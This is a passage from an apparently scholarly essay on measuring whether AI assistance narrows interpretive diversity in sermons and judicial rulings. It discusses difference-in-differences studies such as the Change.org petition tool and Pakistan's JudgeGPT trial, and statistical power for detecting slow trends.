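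Above the Law's *Dear Law Review editors* warns editors that no detector, including Pangram, is foolproof, and cites a study in which detectors penalized acceptable editing of published abstracts. Missed AI use matters more for interpretive diversity, since Pangram would miss a scholar who took an interpretation from AI but wrote the text without it. A scan of sermons for AI vocabulary would have the same problem.

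### Errors that appeal courts correct

A higher court can overturn a bad ruling, a safeguard that few preachers have. A prominent recent example is *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a challenge to a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programs and the teaching of certain "divisive concepts" in public schools. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law with an order that contained AI fabrications. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. The law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) adds that the order cited an appeals decision that doesn't exist and quoted invented passages of the law. The district court called the errors clerical and said that a clerk had used a generative AI tool.

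On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit sent the case to a different judge. It also threw out a later injunction Wingate had issued in August 2025.

The ruling shows that appeals courts can catch invented facts and cases, which anyone can check against the record. It isn't evidence that AI has narrowed the range of judges' readings, or that appeals would prevent such narrowing. A judge who accepts the reading of a statute that a chatbot usually gives, and supports it with real precedents, has made no error of this kind. An appeals court might well affirm that judge's decision, especially if the reading is conventional.

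The Fifth Circuit's decision did narrow the range of readings in another way. The plaintiffs feared that Mississippi's DEI ban would prohibit classroom discussion of Juneteenth, the Ku Klux Klan and *Of Mice and Men*. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the court rejected this interpretation, so trial judges in the circuit will now have little room to adopt it. AI played no part in this narrowing. Appeals courts routinely reduce interpretive diversity because settling such questions is part of their job.

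### Greater consistency or fewer arguments

Lawyers disagree about whether convergence is a loss. The Slaw column opposes convergence that comes from a model's defaults, but also mentions the opposing view. In a recent doctoral dissertation, the Canadian lawyer Jon Khan argues that Canadian law would benefit if judges wrote their reasons in a more standardized way. Chinese courts have promoted software that searches for similar cases, partly so that judges will decide such cases alike.

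However, consistency does not help if the shared answer is bad. The Slaw column cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote more than 140,000 legal memos and systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal. If judges all relied on such memos, they would treat similar cases alike, but many defendants would be worse off.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between a rule's core of clear cases and a fringe where its wording doesn't settle whether it applies. In Hart's example, a ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. If two judges disagree about a car, one has probably made a mistake, and AI help that removed the difference would be welcome, but if they disagree about a bicycle, each may have a good argument.

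Studies of outcomes alone can't distinguish these kinds of disagreement. For example, ten judges might hear similar claims under one clause. Five read the clause broadly and rule for the plaintiff in 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% of their cases. The other five read it narrowly and rule for the plaintiff in 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The standard deviation of the ten rates is 31 percentage points.

If AI led judges who share a reading to apply it in the same way, only the arbitrary differences would disappear, and the standard deviation would fall to 30. If AI instead led all ten judges to adopt the broad reading, but they still applied it as unevenly as the first five do, the standard deviation would fall to 7. A study that measured only outcomes would therefore show a large gain in consistency when half the judges had abandoned a reading, and almost none when AI had removed only arbitrary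 differences.

To distinguish a gain in consistency from a loss of interpretive diversity, researchers should record which reading each ruling adopts as well as who won. They can then separate the variation between judges that comes from different readings from the variation that remains among judges with the same reading. Rulings have become more consistent if judges with the same reading vary less, whereas a fall in the variation from different readings means that judges are defending fewer positions or are less evenly split among them.

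Judges can also invent a reading to justify a result they already wanted. Researchers can check whether a judge keeps to her reading when it helps the kind of party she usually rules against. If she doesn't, they should count the difference as arbitrary even though she gave reasons for it.

Researchers should also exclude any clause once Congress has amended it or a higher court has settled its meaning, because judges are then supposed to agree. For the remaining clauses, they should compare the rulings with the parties' briefs. If lawyers still argue for the narrow reading and judges reject it with reasons, that reading has lost but remains available to a later court. If it has also disappeared from the briefs, dissents and law reviews, a court that reconsiders the clause may never hear the argument for it.

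Differences in interpretation cause problems even when each reading is backed by argument. While circuits disagree about a federal statute, the same words give people different rights in different states. The Supreme Court can settle such disagreements, but it hears fewer than 100 cases a year. When it does choose between readings, it relies largely on arguments that lawyers and lower-court judges have already developed. So even someone who wants the law to end up uniform has a reason to want several readings in use until the Court decides.

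## Natural and field experiments in AI adoption

Preachers and judges who use AI differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how they interpret texts. For example, pastors in Holiness churches use AI more than Lutheran pastors do, so comparing users' sermons with nonusers' would partly compare denominations. Following the same preachers before and after they adopt AI avoids this problem, but their sermons could also change because the news and the preaching guides change over the same years.

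### Comparing changes instead of levels

A difference-in-differences design deals with both problems, at least in principle. Researchers find one group that gains access to AI and another that doesn't, and measure both before and after. They then subtract the second group's change from the first group's:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

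*T* is the value for the group with AI (the treated group) and *C* the value for the group without it (the control group).

Suppose one diocese gives its preachers a sermon assistant and the neighboring diocese does not. The effective number of readings falls from 3.6 to 2.9 in the first and from 3.4 to 3.1 in the second. The estimated effect is −0.7 minus −0.3, or −0.4 readings. In a before-and-after study of the first diocese alone, the whole drop of 0.7 would have been attributed to the assistant. Comparing the two dioceses only afterwards would have shown a gap of 0.2.

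The estimate assumes parallel trends, which here means that the first diocese would also have lost 0.3 readings without the assistant. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the number of readings changed by similar amounts in both dioceses in earlier years, which would make the assumption more believable. Even then, the assumption would fail if a new bishop arrived in the first diocese in the same month as the assistant and promoted one reading.

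Comparing dioceses that start with very different numbers of readings can also produce a false effect. Suppose the diocese that adopts AI starts with 6 effective readings and the other with 3, and both lose 10% for reasons unrelated to AI. The first loses 0.6 and the second 0.3, so the formula gives a false effect of −0.3. Taking logarithms first would correctly give zero, because logarithms compare proportional changes, but it would give the wrong answer if both dioceses would have lost the same number of readings without AI. It is safer to choose groups that start out about equally diverse.

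### Why whole courts or dioceses have to differ

Interpretive diversity can only be measured across a group of texts, such as the sermons preached in a diocese. Researchers could give AI to a random half of the preachers in one diocese and compare the variety within each half, much as the essay experiments did. But preachers in the same diocese read and hear one another, so the AI could also influence the half without it. Measuring its effect on a whole diocese requires comparing entire dioceses, courts or websites that differ in their exposure to AI. This makes the effective sample very small. Ten thousand sermons from two dioceses count as only two observations, and any other event that affects just one of the dioceses will look like an effect of AI.

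The treated group can also influence the control group, which researchers call a spillover. Suppose the assistant causes the first diocese to lose 0.4 readings, and the second loses 0.1 because its preachers borrow from the first diocese's sermons online. The formula then gives a loss of only 0.3. If the second diocese also lost 0.4, the formula would give zero. An estimate of zero can therefore mean that AI changed nothing or that it changed both groups equally.

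Early adoption is hard to study for yet another reason. If a share *a* of the texts in a pool is AI-assisted, the mean pairwise similarity of a large pool is

$$H = a^2 H_{AA} + 2a(1-a)H_{AU} + (1-a)^2 H_{UU}$$

where the three terms cover pairs of assisted texts, mixed pairs and pairs of unaided texts. Suppose that AI makes assisted texts more like one another but no closer to the unaided ones, so that only the first kind of pair changes. If 24% of sermons are AI-assisted, in line with Barna's survey, just 6% of the pairs are affected. At 68% adoption, 46% are. A study in the first years should expect a very small rise in similarity, even if the eventual rise is large.

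### A writing tool on a petition site

In 2023, the website Change.org came close to running this kind of experiment by accident when it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. After a trial period from April to September, the tool became fully available in the United States, Britain and Canada on October 2, but not in Australia until late December. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) compared the countries during the eleven weeks in between. They left out the trial period because they couldn't tell who had access to the tool then.

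Access to the tool raised the mean pairwise similarity of the petitions' embeddings, computed for each country and week, by 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063), from an average of 0.240 before the tool. The petitions thus became more alike even as the vocabulary within each one became about 6% more varied.

The study compares people who had the tool, whether or not they used it, with people who did not have it. This avoids bias from people choosing whether to use AI, but the control group was not free of AI. A classifier that Corpus and colleagues trained to recognize the tool's output labeled 67.9% of petitions in the three treated countries as AI-generated in the last of the eleven weeks, and 27.7% of Australian ones. The Australian figure probably reflects both classifier error and people using ChatGPT on their own.

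Australia, the control country, also had AI-generated petitions, so the estimated 0.056 rise in similarity is probably too low. Pairs of AI-generated petitions made up 46% of all pairs in the treated countries and 8% in Australia. If only those pairs became more alike, they are about 0.15 more similar than other pairs, and a control country with no AI use would have given an estimate of about 0.067. These figures are rough because the shares come from a single week and the classifier makes mistakes.

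The narrow confidence interval reflects how much similarity varied over time, but it cannot rule out that something else set Australia apart that autumn. Hamas attacked Israel five days after the full launch, and Australia held a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body the following week. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of news that influences all four countries equally, but not the effect of news that influences one country more. Still, the estimated effect was about 0.05 in each of the eleven weeks, which a short burst of news would not easily explain.

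Length is a bigger worry. The tool made the median petition 49% longer, and the main measure of similarity does not adjust for length. Liu and Shu showed by simulation that a change in length in one group can produce a false difference-in-differences effect. OpenAI's embedding model may be either less or more sensitive to length than the models they tested. The length placebo would be an easy way to find out.

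Even a rise that survived that check would be weak evidence of what petitioners wanted. After the launch, "implement" and "establish" became much more common in petition titles, where short verbs such as "stop" and "let" had dominated. If the tool turns a petition to stop trucks on one street into a call to "implement traffic safety measures", and a petition to let dogs into a park into a call to "establish inclusive recreational spaces", the petitions look more alike, but the two petitioners still want different things. Similarly, in Burtch's study of Kaggle contests, code became more alike in wording but not detectably in approach.

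There is fairly good evidence that newcomers did not cause the changes. The number of people writing petitions stayed close to a forecast based on earlier years. Corpus and colleagues also looked at 4,611 people who had written more than one petition. Their second petitions were 39% longer than their first if they gained access to the tool in between, compared with about 6% longer if they had no access either time. That analysis covers length, vocabulary, reading level and readers' responses, so it doesn't show whether the same people began to write more alike.

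Change.org's tool probably homogenizes writing more than ordinary chatbot use does, because every writer gets the same model with the same hidden instructions. A pastor who pastes her own notes into ChatGPT gives the model more material. A denomination that built its own sermon assistant, or a court system that gave all its judges the same tool, would be more comparable to Change.org.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

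In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a randomized trial with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 district courts. They worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains judges, to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes for matching keywords. It passes the ten best passages to the model, which cites them in footnotes.

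Chance decided which of three groups each judge joined:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work, with practice in checking its answers |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Judges with targeted training submitted about 212 more prompts than the control group, while judges with access and the generic course submitted only 25 more. For the average judge, 40% of conversations were general legal questions, 17% asked for edits to existing text, 15% asked for new text and 8% asked how to rule in a specific case. Targeted training moved judges toward editing and summarizing and away from open legal questions, which they had been warned were especially likely to produce invented answers.

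This mix matters for interpretive diversity, because legal questions are more likely than requests for edits to change a judge's reading of a statute.

Court records exist only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024, then compared the change in resolved cases between districts with higher and lower shares. A district at the median share, 20%, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases in the year, which is 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per resolved case within the district courts fell by less than 1%, which could be due to chance. Reviews by higher courts will take years to appear in the records.

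I'd treat the 6.3% with some caution. The order in which volunteers got the tool was random, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not, and districts with many keen volunteers may have been improving anyway. (The districts did look similar beforehand on the characteristics the researchers checked.) Another 492 judges received the tool in September 2024, and the exposure measure leaves them out even though their work counts toward the same year's totals. The summary statistics also list values of the treated "share" as high as 48, although a share can't exceed 1. This may only be a labeling mistake, but the whole estimate depends on that variable.

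Pakistan has no systematic digital archive of trial court judgments, so the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had written before and after the intervention and submitted as part of their courses. The main text results cover at most 259 judges. The table gives the estimated effect of using JudgeGPT after targeted training, with a margin of two standard errors.

| Outcome | Control average | Estimated effect | Margin |
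|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a detector classed as AI-generated | 15% | +8.5 points | ±8.4 |
| Length in words | 1,848 | −104 | ±442 |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 | ±6.1 |
| Later opinion preferred to the judge's earlier one | 42% | +17 points | ±18 |

The last row comes from GPT-5-mini, which compared pairs of opinions by the same judge. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 such pairs agreed with its choice about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Readability and a model's ratings of gender and religious bias did not change. The trial found no sign that AI made the opinions worse, but its margins of error are wide enough that it could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

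Even the increase in AI text is less certain than it seems. Among the judges whose opinions were available, random assignment only weakly predicted who used the tool, which makes the usual margins of error unreliable. A test designed for this problem does not rule out zero effect on AI text (p = 0.16 in the results table, 0.194 in the discussion). The same test rejects zero effect on the number of references (p = 0.037), although neither group's estimate is significant alone. With five outcomes tested, this result could easily be chance. But if judges with JudgeGPT do cite fewer authorities, their arguments have changed, and it would be worth knowing whether they now cite the same ones as each other.

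The control group's 15% also affects the comparison. In a later survey, 55% of control judges said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares judges who had a purpose-built assistant with judges who could use any other AI tools they found, so any effect on diversity would be smaller than in a comparison with judges who used no AI.

Treated and control judges often worked in the same districts. Mehmood and colleagues gave each judge a password-protected account and threatened to disqualify anyone who shared it. They found that control judges' attitudes and reported AI use were no different in districts where colleagues used JudgeGPT heavily. This is decent evidence that judges didn't share accounts, but it doesn't show whether a control judge picked up an argument from a colleague's AI-assisted ruling.

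### What a second look at the opinions could test

None of the outcomes described above shows whether judges became more like one another, though the material needed to find out already exists. Each judge's opinions could improve over time whether the judges' opinions converged or diverged.

The simplest re-analysis would compute the mean pairwise similarity between different judges' opinions within each group, before and after the training, and then apply the difference-in-differences formula directly. The analysis should include only the judges who began in February 2025, since the control group started then and most judges with targeted training started earlier. Otherwise, a new statute or a change in the kinds of cases between 2024 and 2025 could be mistaken for an effect of JudgeGPT. Researchers would also have to compare only opinions of similar length from the same type of case, such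 as bail orders or land disputes.

The sample would be small. If the February judges submitted opinions at the average rate, about 30 to 36 judges in each group would have usable texts. Thirty judges form 435 pairs, but each judge appears in 29 of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. A test that repeatedly shuffles the judges among the groups would account for this, but it would detect only a fairly large effect. A second problem is that judges submitted these opinions for a course, and the assignments in the targeted course required them to use AI. Opinions from their ordinary caseload would be better evidence, if the courts released them.

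Studying citations could reveal more than studying similarity. JudgeGPT offers ten passages per search, so judges who describe their cases in similar words will see the same precedents. Researchers could calculate the effective number of authorities cited in each group. If the logs preserve the footnotes, they could also trace a precedent from the search results to a ruling, to distinguish judges who found it through JudgeGPT from those who already knew it.

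To study how judges interpret the law, the best starting point is a question that several of them put to JudgeGPT. One judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person before the family court when filing a new suit. If enough others asked the same thing, coders could record what JudgeGPT told each of them and how they later ruled, then compare those rulings with the control group's. Unanimous rulings from the judges who used JudgeGPT would suggest a loss of diversity only if the control judges still disagreed and the law left the point open.

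Comparing the two groups with access can also test whether polishing and asking have different effects. Targeted training increased editing and reduced open questions as a share of use, although it increased use overall. If polishing mainly affects style and asking mainly affects how judges interpret the law, the trained judges' opinions should have become more alike in wording, with less change in what they decided the law means. The opposite result would be surprising and more worrying, because it would mean that careful training does not protect interpretation.

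### Court rollouts in China and Brazil

The courts of China and Brazil may offer larger natural experiments. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani trial, compares how these two countries and the United States have brought AI into their courts. China's Same Type Case Reference system finds and analyzes similar cases and drafts judgments, and individual regions have added their own tools. In Brazil, which has one of the highest litigation rates in the world, courts are building their own generative systems under national rules that ban some uses and treat others as high-risk.

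If a tool reached some courts a year before others, researchers could use the late courts as controls, as Corpus and colleagues did with Australia. They would need to know when each court's judges could first use the tool, because an official announcement may come months earlier or later. They would also need rulings from before and after the tool arrived, including routine ones.

Parallel trends would be hard to defend in either Brazil or China. In Brazil, a court tends to want a drafting tool when thousands of nearly identical lawsuits arrive, say from customers of one bank, and those lawsuits make its rulings more alike with or without the tool. In China, the software is partly meant to make judges decide similar cases alike, so a court might install it and order judges to follow earlier rulings in the same week. A difference-in-differences estimate would then combine the effects of the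 software and the order. Comparing rulings only within one type of claim would help in Brazil but not in China.

Brazil's decentralized tools could also allow a comparison between courts. If two courts adopted assistants that favor different readings of the same federal statute, researchers could test whether rulings became more uniform within each court but diverged between the two.

### Bans and outages

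Some natural experiments come from a loss of access to AI, as when Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for most of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while searches for ways around the block increased. The paper measures output rather than variety, but it shows how quickly people can get around a loss of access that researchers are relying on.

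Italy's ban on ChatGPT covered Easter, so in theory a researcher could compare that Sunday's homilies in Italy with those in Spain. I doubt this would work, because ChatGPT was only four months old. If only 2% of priests had been using it, both homilies would have been AI-assisted in just 0.04% of pairs. A ban today would affect far more writers.

Service outages are attractive natural experiments because they are more frequent and nobody chooses their timing. A chatbot outage on a Saturday night would affect pastors who hadn't finished their sermons. But an outage usually affects every user at once, so researchers have to compare users with nonusers, or that Sunday's sermons with those from other Sundays. Pastors who leave their sermons to the last minute are also not typical. The main problem is that pastors would still know the readings they had already learned from the chatbot. If sermons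 were just as similar to one another during the outage, that could mean that AI has no effect or that its effect has lasted.

### What Wikipedia and online journals did

Researchers can also randomize texts instead of people. For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had more than 150 new Wikipedia articles written about Irish Supreme Court decisions, then published a random half and held back the rest. Decisions with a published article received over 20% more citations from judges. The increase came mainly from the High Court, whose judges hear cases at first instance, and was largely absent from the appeal courts.

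This design doesn't depend on knowing which judges use Wikipedia, because the cases were chosen at random and every judge could see the same articles. It also gives strong evidence that a convenient summary can change which authorities trained interpreters rely on. It doesn't show that Wikipedia made citations less diverse, because articles about famous cases would concentrate citations further, while articles about neglected cases would spread them more evenly.

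A court could run the same kind of test with an assistant like JudgeGPT. When several precedents match a query equally well, the software could list them in random order. If judges mostly cited whichever came first, a fixed order would be narrowing their arguments, and the court could reduce the problem by continuing to shuffle the results. This test is easier to justify than withholding articles or tools because no judge would lose access to a relevant case.

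The longest-running dispute about whether a research tool narrows what people read concerns online journals. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans analyzed a database of 34 million articles and found that as more of a journal's back issues went online, authors cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles. His explanation was that browsing printed volumes exposes readers to work they weren't looking for, whereas searching and following links leads them quickly to the prevailing opinion.

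Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) replied with *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007*. They found that citations had been spreading over a larger share of the literature.

Both findings can be right. Evans estimated the effect of greater online availability on citations, given everything else that was changing, while his critics measured the net result of all the changes. Online access may have narrowed citation somewhat while other changes, such as longer reference lists, widened it by more. AI could similarly narrow the range of interpretations in sermons or rulings while other changes widen it. For example, a difference-in-differences study might correctly find that a chatbot reduces the number of readings in a tradition by 0.4, even as new seminaries and new immigrant congregations add one.

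## Data that would tell resilience from slow homogenization

A difference-in-differences study can estimate how many readings a chatbot removed from a diocese's sermons in one year, but not whether those readings will come back. Resilience and slow homogenization are claims about what happens over decades. Many results from the first few years fit either claim, so researchers should decide in advance which observations would favor one over the other.

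### What each outcome predicts

| Evidence | Slow homogenization | Resilience | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend after adoption | The effective number of readings keeps falling, beyond any earlier trend | It stays level, or dips and returns | A dip in the first few years |
| Degree of AI use | Pools with more AI use lose more readings | Losses don't follow AI use, or soon stop growing | No difference while few people use AI |
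| Unassisted work by heavy users | It drifts toward the chatbots' usual readings | It stays as varied as before | More uniform wording with the same readings |
| Withdrawal of the tools | Diversity stays low, especially after long use | Diversity returns | A quick return after brief use |
| Minority readings | The rarest disappear first and stay away | Some preachers still defend them years later | One reading missing from one sample |
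| New readings | Few appear, or the same one appears everywhere | Different ones keep appearing and some last | A burst of new readings soon after adoption |
| Distance between communities | It shrinks, or it grows while each community narrows | It holds steady, and so does variety within each | A growing distance, without figures for variety within each |

Diversity can dip and then recover if it is resilient, so an early decline can't distinguish resilience from slow homogenization. The shared phrases that Kosch and colleagues counted in CHI papers became more common in 2021 and fell back in 2026. An observer could have reported convergence in 2025 and a recovery a year later. If the phrases are common again in the 2027 papers, the report of a recovery will have been premature too.

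How change varies with AI use is more informative, because there is no obvious reason a war or a new seminary would affect heavy users more than light ones. But heavy users may have been different to begin with. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research finding that students who had enjoyed writing before AI tended to add their own thinking to its output, while those who had struggled were more likely to adopt its text wholesale. If pastors behave similarly, the heaviest users may be people who already preached the stock lesson. Researchers should therefore compare how much each preacher has changed rather than how conventional each one is now.

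Unassisted work mainly shows whether a loss of interpretive diversity is reversible. A town's pastors might all defend their own readings when they write without AI and still preach the chatbot's reading every Sunday. Their congregations would hear less variety for as long as that continued, but the pastors would still know their own readings.

Withdrawing the tools tests the same thing, as in the experiment that took ChatGPT away from college students. The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished between how fast a system recovers after a disturbance and how large a disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different system. A short outage tests only the speed of recovery. A preacher who learned Levine's reading of the Good Samaritan in seminary can return to it the following Sunday, but one whose teachers had stopped mentioning it cannot. If slow homogenization is under way, recovery should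 be weaker after ten years of use than after one.

Minority readings are probably the most direct evidence, provided the samples are large enough. One sample of 100 sermons can easily miss a reading that 1% of preachers use, but the chance that three such samples in a row miss it is only about 5%. Slow homogenization would be hardest to reconcile with a decade in which most preachers adopted AI and the heavy users still defended the rare readings as often as before.

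### Why the first years reveal little

AI's effect on a pool's mean pairwise similarity, *H*, is small at low adoption because few pairs consist of two AI-assisted texts. In an invented example, two assisted sermons have a similarity of 0.26, a mixed pair 0.21 and two unaided sermons 0.20. *H* then rises by 0.0056 at 20% adoption, 0.02 at 50% and 0.06 at full adoption. Because the rise at 20% adoption is less than a tenth of the final effect, finding no rise at that stage would be weak evidence of resilience.

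If *a* is the share of assisted sermons, and the subscripts mark assisted (*A*) and unaided (*U*) texts, the rise in *H* is

$$H - H_{UU} = 2a(H_{AU} - H_{UU}) + a^2(H_{AA} + H_{UU} - 2H_{AU})$$

The last bracket is the squared distance between the average assisted text and the average unaided one. (Liu and Shu use the same expression for the distance between left-wing and right-wing comments.) A squared distance can't be negative, so a graph of *H* against adoption can curve upward but not downward. Extending a straight line from the early years will therefore tend to underestimate *H* in later years. This assumes that assisted and unaided texts keep the same character as adoption spreads. They may not, since late adopters may use AI more cautiously and the models change.

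The first bracket can be negative, in which case diversity rises before it falls. This can happen with coded readings, where two sermons have similarity 1 if they share a reading and 0 if they don't. *H* is then the chance that two random sermons share a reading, and 1/*H* is the order-2 Hill number.

Suppose unaided preachers divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among charity, the allegory, Zimmermann's reading and Levine's. A chatbot favors Levine's, so assisted preachers divide 10%, 10%, 10% and 70%. The order-2 number starts at 3.3 and rises to 3.8 at 20% adoption, because AI is spreading a reading that used to be rare. It then falls to 3.3 at 56% adoption and 1.9 at full adoption. Even a careful researcher who stopped measuring at 20% adoption would report that AI had made interpretation more diverse.

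Comparing assisted sermons with one another can reveal homogenization even when too few preachers use AI to change the whole pool much. In the embedding example, assisted pairs are 0.06 more similar than unaided pairs whether 5% or 95% of preachers use AI. Researchers should report both the comparison between groups, because it gives early warning, and the figure for the whole pool, because that is what congregations hear.

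The comparison between groups also has a weakness, because unaided texts can change too. Kosch and colleagues cite a study that found that words typical of chatbots became more common in unscripted academic podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Utami and Sasano suggest that reading a lot of AI text may gradually shift writing norms, though they did not test this. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that AI-generated peer reviews already affect the standards for all papers, including those written without AI.

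In the example, suppose this kind of influence makes unaided pairs and mixed pairs each 0.005 more alike. At 20% adoption, the rise in the whole pool nearly doubles, from 0.0056 to 0.0104. But the gap between assisted and unaided pairs shrinks from 0.060 to 0.055, so a study that compared only sermons from the same year would find a smaller effect even though the real effect had grown. Researchers need texts from before late 2022 to detect that the unaided sermons have changed.

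### How long a slow decline takes to detect

A decline of 2% a year is small compared with the variation that chance alone produces from one month to the next. Suppose researchers measure diversity every month for *n* months, and the random variation around the trend has standard deviation *σ*. If each month's variation is independent of the last, the uncertainty in the estimated monthly slope is roughly

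$$SE \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n^3}}$$

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the true slope must be about 2.8 times this standard error. A decline of 0.1*σ* a year therefore takes about nine years to detect, and one of 0.3*σ* takes about four and a half.

Those are the best cases. Autocorrelation, which means that a high month tends to follow another high month, produces stretches that look like trends. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out the cost for environmental records such as ozone levels. If *φ* is the correlation between one month's variation and the next, the required time grows by a factor of about

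$$\left(\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}\right)^{1/3}$$

which is 1.44 for a correlation of 0.5.

Slow homogenization also has to depart from the earlier trend, which researchers have to estimate from limited data. If the baseline is as long as the follow-up, estimating that trend multiplies the time needed by another 1.26.

| Change in diversity per year | Independent months | Autocorrelation of 0.5 | Autocorrelation of 0.5, earlier trend estimated |
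|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*σ* | 9.2 years | 13.3 years | 16.8 years, plus 16.8 of baseline |
| 0.2*σ* | 5.8 years | 8.4 years | 10.6 years, plus 10.6 of baseline |
| 0.3*σ* | 4.4 years | 6.4 years | 8.1 years, plus 8.1 of baseline |

Collecting more data after ChatGPT's release can't make up for a short baseline. If researchers have only five years of data from before the release, and their model allows both the level and the slope to change at that point, they will never have an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope smaller than about 0.25*σ* a year. The uncertainty about the old trend is too large by itself, even if the monthly measurements are independent.

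Coding more texts shortens the time needed to detect a decline, but less than proportionally. If readings split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the effective number of readings estimated from 18 sermons a month has random variation (*σ*) of about 10%. A decline of 2% a year is then 0.2*σ* a year and takes 5.8 years to detect if the months are independent. Quadrupling the sample to 72 sermons a month halves the variation but only shortens the detection time to 3.7 years.

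A passage that returns every three years gives too few points for a monthly series, so researchers would compare whole rounds. If a tradition lost 2% of its interpretive diversity a year, it would lose 6% over three years, and researchers would need nearly 800 coded sermons per round to detect the loss. Over nine years the loss would be 17%, and about 90 sermons per round would be enough. These numbers allow only for random variation in which sermons are sampled. A news story that influences every preacher in one round adds variation that a larger sample can't reduce, so it is better to spread the coding over several passages.

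Changes in how researchers collect the data also increase the time needed to detect a trend. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a sudden shift of unknown size halfway through a record, such as one caused by a new instrument, adds 50% or more to that time. A new transcription program could cause a similar shift in an archive of sermons. They show that running the old and new instruments side by side for a while recovers much of the lost precision. For sermons, that would mean transcribing a few hundred recordings with both programs.

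*The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a simulation study prompted by school closures during the pandemic, concludes that the method can work with few time points, depending on the size of the effect. That is reasonable for schools that closed overnight, but less helpful for studying a slow drift. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated series of 10 to 100 periods and found that a sudden jump was easier to detect than a change in slope in short series, while the reverse was true in long ones. Early studies of AI are therefore better suited to detecting a sudden jump than the gradual change expected from slow homogenization.

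Even long records can fail to reveal a trend. *Long term amphibian monitoring at wetlands lacks power to detect population trends* found that 24 years of continuous trapping data were not enough, because the number of breeding animals varied so much.

Comparing one year with the next can miss a slow change, as the CHI papers show. Kosch and colleagues measured how much the frequencies of words such as "of" and "the" changed between conferences. The change from 2022 to 2023 was the smallest in the conference's history, and nearly all the recent yearly changes were among the smallest. Yet the change from 2016 to 2026 was the largest of any ten-year span, because the small changes went in the same direction. That record depends partly on the provisional 2026 papers, and the other two spans that reach the AI years rank only fourth and tenth of 34. The measure also tracks the conference's average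 style, not its diversity, but diversity could decline through small yearly changes too.

### What would count as evidence of resilience

Most studies of interpretive diversity will have so little statistical power in the early years that they will probably find no significant decline, whether or not one is happening. Calling those results resilience would be a mistake. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result is an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none.

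An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers assume that the decline is large enough to matter, and reject that assumption only if the data rule out a decline of that size. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the limit on the smallest effect anyone would care about and fixing it before seeing the data. Otherwise a team could choose a limit to fit its results.

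*A statistical test to show negligible trend* (Dixon and Pechmann, 2005) proposes treating an animal population's trend as negligible if the population would take more than 20 years to halve or double. Only one of the four amphibian populations tested gave significant evidence of a negligible trend.

Their limit would be too generous for interpretive diversity. It allows a loss of up to about 3.4% a year, so a tradition losing 2% a year would pass. A limit of 1% a year, or 18% over twenty years, seems more defensible. Traditions could reasonably choose different limits, since a court system that wants like cases decided alike can accept losses that a school of Talmud study would not.

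Dixon and Pechmann's test has an upper limit as well as a lower one, but a rise in diversity doesn't count against resilience, so only the lower limit matters here. Researchers would check whether the 90% confidence interval for the trend lies entirely above −1% a year. Four invented results show how this differs from the usual test for a decline:

| Estimated trend per year | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion with a limit of −1% |
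|---|---|---|
| −2.0% | −2.7% to −1.3% | A decline large enough to matter |
| −0.3% | −1.3% to +0.7% | Undecided |
| −0.3% | −0.8% to +0.2% | Resilience, by the stated standard |
| −0.6% | −0.9% to −0.3% | A real decline, but too small to matter by the stated standard |

The second and third results have the same estimate, and neither shows a significant decline. Only the third is evidence of resilience, because its interval is narrow enough to exclude a loss of 1% a year. The fourth result is a decline that is negligible each year but would add up if it continued for a century, so researchers who get this result should keep measuring.

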